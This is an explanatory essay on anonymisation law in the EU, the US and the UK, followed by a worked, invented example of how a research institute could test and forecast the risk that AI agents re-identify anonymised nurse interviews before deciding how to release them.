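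### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a random code in place of each writer's name. Deloitte had no access to the records that linked the codes to people.

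Some commenters complained that the SRB hadn't told them it would share their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, agreed with them and found that Deloitte had received personal data. The court ruled that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone who holds it, according to its own summary, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (CJEU, 2025). But the SRB still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments. The court also held that a personal opinion always relates to the person who expressed it. It then sent the case back to the lower court.

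Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, explains that data is anonymous for a recipient only if the recipient cannot undo the protections and the protections actually prevent identification, even when the recipient cross-checks the data with other sources. Better models can make identification possible even if the recipient still cannot undo the protections. A model might recognise the writing style of some people whose comments the SRB gave to Deloitte, without needing the codes, although the SRB had grouped and generalised the comments, which probably removed much of their style. Stalla-Bourdillon also criticises the court for considering only the intended recipient, and not someone who might steal the data from Deloitte.

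The ruling is much more useful to a hospital that shares records with one research institute than to a hospital that posts them online. According to the EDPB, if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data on, and the next recipient might be able to identify people, the data is personal for that transfer. It can then be personal for the sender too, even if the sender couldn't identify anyone itself.

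The EU may also change the GDPR itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that one amendment would have established that data isn't necessarily personal even if somebody could use it to identify an individual. Europe's privacy regulators objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

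Member states rejected the new definition but looked for another way to clarify the rules on pseudonymised data. A compromise text of 3 September stated that such data isn't personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). The position member states agreed in October keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable (The Brussels Times, 2026, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Even the Commission's version would probably have helped little with open releases, because someone who downloads a file may be able to identify the individuals in it.

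### Releases that nobody can withdraw

The EDPB accepts that the risk of re-identification usually grows as techniques improve and more information becomes available. If the risk stops being insignificant, the data becomes personal again, and organisations are responsible for what they do with it from then on. Under the GDPR, storing data counts as processing it. A university that downloaded an anonymous file in 2020 could therefore be processing personal data in 2030 just by keeping the file.

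The board's main remedy is to reassess the data periodically, which it describes as good practice. A footnote adds that the new guidelines don't require organisations to repeat assessments that found a dataset anonymous under the previous guidance, from 2014. Many of those assessments predate agents that can search the web for a name. If people in a dataset have since become identifiable, the data is no longer anonymous, even if the organisation doesn't have to repeat its assessment.

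Brännvall and colleagues objected in November 2026 that reassessment can't correct a release that nobody can withdraw. They describe a public agency that publishes a file of records under an open licence after testing it against every attack known at the time. A few years later, someone publishes a stronger attack. The agency can reassess the file, conclude that it is now personal data and take it offline, but existing copies still expose the people in it. A company that has given a trained model to a single partner has the same problem, because the partner may later obtain new information about the people in the training data.

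This is a strong objection, because periodic review is useful mainly to organisations that still control the data. The board's draft does recommend "adequate safety margins", which can be applied before release, for assessments that depend on what particular recipients can do. But it doesn't say how large a margin should be. Brännvall and colleagues also find it unclear whether the simplified approach, which might seem safer, covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

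The board's predecessor was more specific about the period in a 2007 opinion on the meaning of personal data. It advised an organisation planning to keep data for ten years to consider whether someone could identify people from it in the ninth year. Copies of a published file have no planned end date, so by the same reasoning a publisher should look ahead for at least the data's secrecy lifetime.

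It is also unclear what happens to a publisher whose careful forecast turns out to be wrong. The EDPB refers to a 2023 ruling under which regulators can fine an organisation only for an intentional or negligent breach. A publisher who recorded the attacks it tried and the improvements it expected would probably be in a better position than one who never considered the future. The EDPB already expects organisations to document their anonymisation and testing and to keep those records.

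Brännvall and colleagues list other questions that the draft leaves open:

- The board doesn't discuss secure processing environments or differential privacy, although both can limit what future attackers learn.
- For an AI model trained on personal data, it is unclear whether the data to assess is the model's parameters or the answers it gives. Someone who has the parameters can examine the model without limit.
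- Tests usually measure the average risk over many records, but the law protects each person. It is unclear what a test has to show about one individual, or how a publisher should prove that the test was strong enough.

Testing for one individual gets harder if the publisher deletes the original data. The board suggests removing a person's records, producing the anonymised data again and comparing the results to see whether an inference depends on those records. If someone withdraws consent after the original data has been deleted, nobody can run that comparison.

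### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but under the HIPAA rules, hospitals and insurers can meet the legal standard for de-identified health data by either removing a fixed list of details or getting an expert's opinion. The UK kept the European test after leaving the EU, and its regulator adds a practical method for applying it.

| Rule | Technology the publisher has to consider | What happens if a new attack appears later |
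|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, as the draft guidelines explain it | Current and reasonably foreseeable | The data can become personal again |
| US: HIPAA list | None in particular | The released data normally keeps its status |
| US: HIPAA expert opinion | Whatever the expert considers relevant | Further releases may need a new opinion |
| UK: "motivated intruder" test | What a determined member of the public could use | The data can become personal again |

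The HIPAA list contains the 18 kinds of detail described earlier, and it still reflects the attacks that people worried about around 2000. The publisher must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining data could identify someone, but under US government guidance from 2012, knowing about research on re-identification methods doesn't by itself count as actual knowledge. A hospital whose staff have read about agents finding the names of interviewees can therefore still rely on the list when releasing doctors' notes. The list is easy to follow and check, and it has worked well for short tables, but it doesn't require publishers to judge what a model could infer from the remaining text.

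An expert can take such attacks into account. The expert must conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, and document the reasons. The rule doesn't require an end date, but some experts limit their opinions to a fixed period because technology and available information change. Under the 2012 guidance, when that period ends, the hospital needs a new opinion for further releases, but the data it has already released doesn't automatically lose its protected status. An end date is useful for a monthly data feed because the hospital can change the next file. If the hospital posts a file online once, an end date gives the people in it no protection after that date.

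At least one US rule applies to de-identified data in the same way as identifiable data. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted commercial deals that give China, Russia and certain other countries access to bulk sensitive data about Americans, even if the seller has anonymised or encrypted it. The threshold is 10,000 people for health data and 100 for genomes. The rule treats these buyers as attackers who may be able to undo the protection.

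In its current guidance on anonymisation, published in March 2025, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asks publishers to imagine a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify people in the data but starts with no special knowledge of them. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. Publishers normally don't have to assume hacking skills, specialist equipment or crimes such as burglary, though valuable data may attract more capable attackers. Stalla-Bourdillon thinks the test helps because it makes publishers consider unexpected recipients as well as intended ones, and distinguish open releases from controlled ones.

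A publisher can run the test by paying someone to play the intruder. A test that gives the intruder only a search engine is out of date, now that anyone can use an AI agent for a few dollars. For an open release, the publisher also has to forecast later tools itself. The ICO recommends reviewing assessments as circumstances change, but like the European advice, this is less useful once copies are in circulation.

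UK law also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without permission from the organisation responsible for de-identifying it. There are defences, including for some kinds of testing. The law may deter a British company with a reputation to lose, but like the law Australia tried to pass, it is weak against attackers who act in secret.

### Does the law treat inferred facts as sensitive?

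In Europe, an inferred fact about an identifiable person is personal data even if the information behind it isn't. In the European Data Protection Board's example, "green is a popular colour" is anonymous, but someone who concludes from it that a man named Connor likes green has created personal data about Connor. The GDPR gives extra protection to some personal data, including data about health, ethnicity, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. It is less clear whether ordinary data also qualifies for this protection if someone could infer one of these facts from it.

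In August 2022, in a case known as *OT*, the Court of Justice took a broad view of what counts as sensitive data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and the authorities published parts of these declarations online. A declaration could include the name of a spouse or partner. The court ruled that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data, because it can indirectly reveal the sexual orientation of the person making the declaration.

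The deduction doesn't have to be certain. In October 2024, in a case about an online pharmacy called Lindenapotheke, the court held that orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even though customers might be buying them for someone else.

In both cases an ordinary reader could make the inference in one step. Neither ruling settles whether data becomes sensitive when only a trained model can make the inference, or how accurate the model has to be. If a model's inference counts whenever it is more accurate than chance, film ratings, shopping records and lists of friends are all sensitive, and more kinds of data will become sensitive as models improve.

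Daniel Solove, a US law professor, argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference makes the legal category of sensitive data unworkable. A law that ignores inference leaves people unprotected against the easiest way to learn sensitive facts about them, but if the law covers inference, nearly all personal data becomes sensitive. Solove would base the rules on how people use data and on the harm and risk that result. This approach suits a publisher deciding what to release because it can cover harms that the GDPR's list of sensitive data misses. Addresses aren't on that list, for example, but an inferred home address can endanger someone hiding from a stalker. However, the approach makes the publisher's duties depend on a forecast of harm, which is harder to check than a list.

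Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law and ethics at Oxford, would regulate the people who draw the inferences. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they argue that European law gives people much less control over what others infer about them than over the data they provide. They propose a right against high-risk inferences, such as those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or affect important decisions but are hard to verify. An organisation would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision and whether the method is reliable. The person affected could then challenge the result.

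This right could help the 980 healthy people whom the model in the earlier example wrongly flagged as ill, because an employer who rejected them would have to defend a prediction that is wrong about 85% of the time. But it would help only if the employer admitted using the model or a regulator found out. A stranger who downloaded the file and spread a rumour anonymously would not have to justify it.

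## How would a publisher make the forecast for a particular dataset?

No regulator or standards body has set out a procedure for forecasting what future attackers will learn from a dataset. According to Brännvall and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST doesn't even explain how to validate a re-identification test, though it asks government agencies to document that they have done so. The method below is only one possible approach, applied to an invented case.

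In this invented example, it is 2027 and a research institute wants to publish interviews with 5,000 nurses about their work, with the nurses' names removed. The institute interviewed each nurse once, and the country has 500,000 nurses. Only the figures credited to studies are real.

### What could harm the nurses, and for how long

The institute reads a few hundred interviews, lists the facts that could harm someone, and estimates a secrecy lifetime for each.

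| What an interview may reveal | Who could use it | Secrecy lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when the nurse works nights | A stalker or former partner | Until the nurse changes jobs |
| Criticism of a manager | The employer | About 10 years |
| A drug error the nurse never reported | The employer, the regulator, the patient's family | 40 years, the rest of a career |
| The nurse's depression or addiction | Employers and insurers | 60 years, the rest of a life |
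| A recognisable patient's illness | Anyone who knows the patient | The patient's lifetime |

The patients never agreed to the release, and a young patient may outlive the nurse. The US government has set a precedent for protecting data over a lifetime by keeping individual census records closed for 72 years.

*Practical approaches to big data privacy over time* (Altman, Wood and colleagues, 2018) gives the census example and a framework for how time changes privacy risk. It divides the risk into identifiability (how easily someone can tell whom a record describes), threats (the range of harmful uses) and vulnerability (how much the person would suffer).

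| What increases | Identifiability | Threats | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age: time since collection | Small decrease | Moderate increase | Moderate decrease |
| Period: how long the study follows the same people | Small increase | Moderate increase | No clear effect |
| Frequency: how often it measures them | Large increase | Small increase | No clear effect |

These entries are judgements based on earlier research, not measurements. The first row means that a file doesn't simply become more dangerous every year. By 2042 few managers will care what a nurse said about them in 2026, but people will have found unplanned uses for the interviews. Altman and colleagues expect identifiability to fall slightly because people change. For example, someone with red hair today may not have it in 30 years. This applies less to interviews about work, because a person's past jobs don't change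 and many people keep them listed on their online profiles.

Interviewing each nurse only once keeps frequency at its lowest, but one interview can cover a long period if a nurse describes 30 years of jobs. Frequency would rise if the institute interviewed the same nurses every year. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026) warns that diaries are especially easy to re-identify because unique details of a life accumulate in them. The institute should therefore avoid publishing repeat interviews in a form that lets readers link those from the same nurse.

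### Who might look for them

Some attackers already have a particular nurse in mind and look for that nurse's interview. A manager has staff rotas and incident reports, and may remember the night the lifts failed. A patient's lawyer has medical records with exact dates. Neither needs AI to recognise a story, but they can't be sure the nurse took part, because the file covers only one nurse in a hundred. A larger sample would remove some of that doubt.

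Others start with the interviews and look for names. An extortionist or a data broker could run an agent on the whole file for $5,000 to $20,000, at the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid. The agent could search professional profiles, the nursing register, local news and hospital newsletters. Researchers will probably be the first to try this, as they were with Anthropic's interviews. Li expects future systems to reach material behind paywalls and in internal databases, so the institute should assume that by 2042 some attacker will have a stolen hospital staff list.

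### Editing and testing the interviews

Removing names isn't enough. Wen and Li ran Presidio, Microsoft's redaction software, on 143 test interviews that at least one of their models had solved. It changed 0.42% of the characters, and at least one model still identified 85% of the speakers. The remaining clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job combined with a project and its dates. In the real Anthropic interviews, the agents' search queries often came from the first answer, where people described their background, so the nurses' opening answers need the most careful editing.

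Li and colleagues tested a more thorough method on the 53 Anthropic interviews they had found identifiable. An agent with web search first works out what makes each speaker identifiable. A language model then masks those passages, writes several replacements, and keeps the version that reveals least. Three attacking models then identified 0 to 7 of the 53 speakers, compared with 26 to 40 when Presidio was used instead.

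The researchers counted pairs that combine a fact about the speaker with something the speaker said, such as a night nurse's distrust of the scheduling software. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of these pairs, so the institute would lose about a quarter of this kind of detail.

After rewriting the interviews, the institute asks the nurses for permission to try to identify them, and 300 agree. It then runs the test as follows:

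1. It fixes the models, the prompts and the definition of success in advance, because choosing them afterwards makes a lucky result more likely.
2. It hires testers who have no part in the decision to publish.
3. The testers attack each interview several times with the strongest agents available, at maximum effort.
4. They repeat the attack with information that a real attacker might get later, such as a staff rota.
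5. The institute compares their answers with the true names.

The publisher needs more than one attack method, because different methods may find different people. Ko and colleagues identified six of Anthropic's scientists, as Li had, but couldn't tell whether they were the same six. The nurses' consent must also cover the agents' search queries, since these send details from the interviews to a search company.

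### What a failed attack proves

Suppose the testers identify nobody. Brännvall and colleagues propose treating this result like a laboratory measurement. The institute should state the smallest risk the test could have detected (its detection limit), whether its results tend to be too high or too low (its bias), and how much chance affects the result (its uncertainty).

If the attack would succeed against a share *q* of the nurses, the probability that it fails 300 times in a row is (1 − *q*)^300. For *q* = 1%, this is about 5%. The institute can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, or up to about 50 of the 5,000 nurses. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of people tested. Lowering the limit to five nurses, or 0.1%, would require 3,000 volunteers.

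The 1% applies only to the attack that the testers used. To estimate how much that attack misses, the institute can add interviews with people it knows to be findable, such as 20 nurses who have written publicly about the same events. If the testers find 12 of these 20, the attack finds about 60% of findable nurses, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.7%, or 83 nurses. But 12 out of 20 is also compatible with a rate of only 36%, which would raise the limit to about 140 nurses. The calculation assumes that the 20 resemble the nurses who are really at risk.

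Relying on volunteers can bias the results, because nurses with something to hide may refuse, and their interviews may contain the most unusual stories. The risk to some people can also be much higher than the average. Brännvall and colleagues cite a test in which an attack on a trained model identified 4% of the records overall but the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. The institute should therefore report separate results for nurses who publish research, hold union office or work in very small hospitals.

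An attacker may also narrow an interview down to a few nurses without singling out the right one. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this when the attacker gives each candidate a probability. Suppose the attacker gives nurse A 60%, nurse B 25% and nurse C 10%. Each candidate's score is their own probability plus the probabilities of all more likely candidates, so A scores 0.60, B 0.85 and C 0.95.

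The institute calculates the true speaker's score for each of the 300 test interviews and takes the 271st smallest, say 0.90. For any other interview, the shortlist contains every candidate who scores 0.90 or less, in this example A and B. If the test interviews are typical of the rest and the true speaker is among the candidates, on average at least 90% of these shortlists will include the speaker.

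The institute could hold back every interview with fewer than 11 names on its shortlist. This would roughly match the 0.09 risk threshold that Huang and colleagues quote from Ontario's privacy commissioner. But their guarantee covers only the attack the institute tested, so a new model, a new prompt or a newer copy of the web requires a new calibration.

### Scenarios for 2032 and 2042

To turn the 2027 test into a forecast, the institute multiplies four numbers:

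People exposed = 5,000 × *A* × *R* × *S*

- *A* is the probability that someone willing to misuse the names attacks the whole file by that date.
- *R* is the share of nurses whom the attack correctly names.
- *S* is the share of those nurses whose interviews still contain something harmful. From the secrecy lifetimes, the institute estimates 50% after five years and 30% after fifteen.

*A* is a guess. For *R*, the institute uses rates from the test and from other studies, because it can't extend a trend in AI progress over fifteen years with any confidence.

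| Scenario | *A* | *R* | Basis for *R* | *S* | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032, low | 30% | 0.2% | A rate the test would probably miss | 50% | 1.5 |
| 2032, middle | 60% | 1% | The upper limit from the test | 50% | 15 |
| 2032, high | 90% | 3.4% | Apparent matches in Anthropic's interviews | 50% | 77 |
| 2042, low | 50% | 1% | The upper limit from the test | 30% | 8 |
| 2042, middle | 80% | 3.4% | Apparent matches in Anthropic's interviews | 30% | 41 |
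| 2042, high | 100% | 25% | Reddit users discussing their careers whom an agent named | 30% | 375 |

The 25% is very uncertain because it comes from Lermen and colleagues' test on 36 people, but it isn't an extreme assumption for fifteen years of progress. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, accuracy rose from 42% with GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, to 95% with GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026. That comparison exaggerates the general trend because GPT-4.1 Mini was small even for its time and the sample contained only interviews that some model had solved.

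An expected number can give a false impression of steady, small losses. The 15 people in the middle scenario for 2032 come from a 60% chance of an attack that exposes 25 nurses and a 40% chance that nobody is exposed.

The success rate *R* matters most and is the hardest to estimate. In the middle scenario for 2042, raising *R* from 1% to 25% increases the result from 12 people to 300. Raising *A* from 50% to 100% increases it only from 26 to 51, and raising *S* from 15% to 60% increases it from 20 to 82. The institute should therefore spend on better tests and editing before it worries about how many attackers there are.

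The table leaves out recognition by people who already know the nurses. If one nurse in a hundred has a manager or former partner who looks for the nurse's interview, and half of these searches succeed, 25 nurses will be recognised without any progress in AI. The table also leaves out mistaken identifications. An attack that correctly names 170 nurses with 80% precision also attributes about 43 interviews to nurses who didn't give them.

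### Comparing four choices

The institute can publish the rewritten interviews openly, publish only summaries, admit approved researchers to a secure processing environment, or release nothing. If it keeps the original interviews, a thief could steal them under any of these options. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a theft by 2042, the thief can identify half the nurses, and 30% of those nurses' interviews could still do harm. The expected number of nurses exposed is then 15. Letting researchers work with the originals might double the chance of a theft, which would raise the expected number to 30.

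| Choice | Exposed by 2042: low, middle and high scenario | What researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 23, 56, 390 | Rewritten interviews, available to anyone |
| Secure processing environment | 30, 30, 30 | Full interviews, for approved users |
| Summaries only | 15, 15, 15 | Answers to questions the institute thought of |
| No release | 15, 15, 15, or none if the institute deletes the originals | Nothing |

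In the low scenario, open release exposes fewer people than the secure environment, because the public gets rewritten interviews while the environment holds the originals. The institute could reduce the difference by putting rewritten interviews in the environment too. In the high scenario, open release is 13 times as harmful as the secure environment.

A secure environment also makes the forecast easier. Brännvall and colleagues argue that if a user's access ends on a known date, the operator has to foresee the technology only up to that date. The institute can then make a series of two-year forecasts instead of one 40-year forecast. These shorter forecasts don't cover what users remember or quotations that leave the environment, and neither do the figures above. The figure of 15 for summaries is based on the assumption that the institute adds enough noise to stop anyone from extracting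 facts about individual nurses.

Withholding data has downsides too. The Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families in Massachusetts since 1948, led to the discovery of risk factors for heart disease. About 35 years after it began, researchers started using it to study participants' DNA, which its founders couldn't have planned. Altman and colleagues cite the study to show the value of keeping detailed data for decades, but Framingham controls access to its data, so the example supports sharing data more than it supports releasing data openly. Gadotti and colleagues give shorter examples, such as the use of mobile phone data to estimate how many people earthquakes had displaced.

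The best evidence on the effects of restricting data comes from genetics. Around 2001 the company Celera let others use its human gene sequences only under contracts that limited redistribution and commercial use, while the public Human Genome Project released its sequences freely. The economist Heidi Williams compared the two groups of genes in 2013 and found that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by roughly 20% to 30%.

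Suppose open release of the nurses' interviews would lead to 40 studies by 2042, and controlled access would reduce this by 30%, to 28. Open release would produce 12 more studies and expose 26 more nurses in the middle scenario, or about two per additional study. In the high scenario, it would expose 30 per additional study. The good done by a study that helped hospitals prevent drug errors could easily outweigh that exposure, but the benefits would go mainly to patients while the nurses bore the risk. The loss from controlled access might also be smaller than for Celera's genes, because approved researchers would see the full interviews while the public would see only the rewritten ones.

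Some researchers release almost nothing. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a study based on interviews about health services, keeps its transcripts private and offers relevant excerpts on request. That is reasonable for a small study, but doing the same with 5,000 interviews would waste much of their value.

Given these numbers, the institute should keep most of the interviews in a secure environment and publish summaries for everyone else. It could also openly publish rewritten versions of a few hundred interviews whose nurses have seen what current models infer from them and still agree to publication. Altman and colleagues describe a similar system of tiered access, in which the public gets a protected version and approved researchers can apply for more detail.

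### What to watch and what can still be done

Once some interviews are public, the institute should repeat its test every year on the same 300 nurses, using the best new models. If the true identification rate has risen to 1%, a test has a 95% chance of identifying at least one person. If the rate is 0.2%, that chance is 45%, so a single year with no identifications is weak evidence of a lower rate.

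The institute should also watch for new auxiliary information, such as a leaked staff database or a nursing register that begins to list past employers. It could plant a few decoy interviews to help detect attacks. Each decoy would lead to an invented nurse with a web page and an email address, and a message to that address would suggest that somebody had tried to identify the speaker. The institute would have to tell users that the file contains decoys, so that nobody treats the invented interviews as evidence about nurses.

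Brännvall and colleagues recommend that the original test report list the events that require a new assessment. The institute could decide in advance, for example, that if the yearly test produces one correct identification, it will stop all downloads until it has investigated. It can also ask websites to remove copies, but only those it knows about.

Warning the nurses early may help more, because they can then talk to a lawyer or tell their families before a stranger does. To warn them, the institute needs a list that links names to interviews, which would be very useful to a thief. It should store that list offline and apart from the interviews.

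A publisher can prevent some harm even if an attack succeeds. Before release, the institute could ask hospitals and the nursing regulator to agree not to use the interviews in disciplinary cases. This would lower *S*, the share who could still suffer, but it would not make nurses harder to identify or protect them from stalkers.

The institute can also publish the open part in stages, so that it can stop after a warning and protect the people whose interviews are still unpublished. If enough nurses agreed to open release, it could publish 500 interviews a year from 2027. If a much better attack appeared early in 2029, 4,000 of the 5,000 interviews would still be unpublished. The drawback is that researchers would have to wait until 2036 for the full set even if no such attack appeared.
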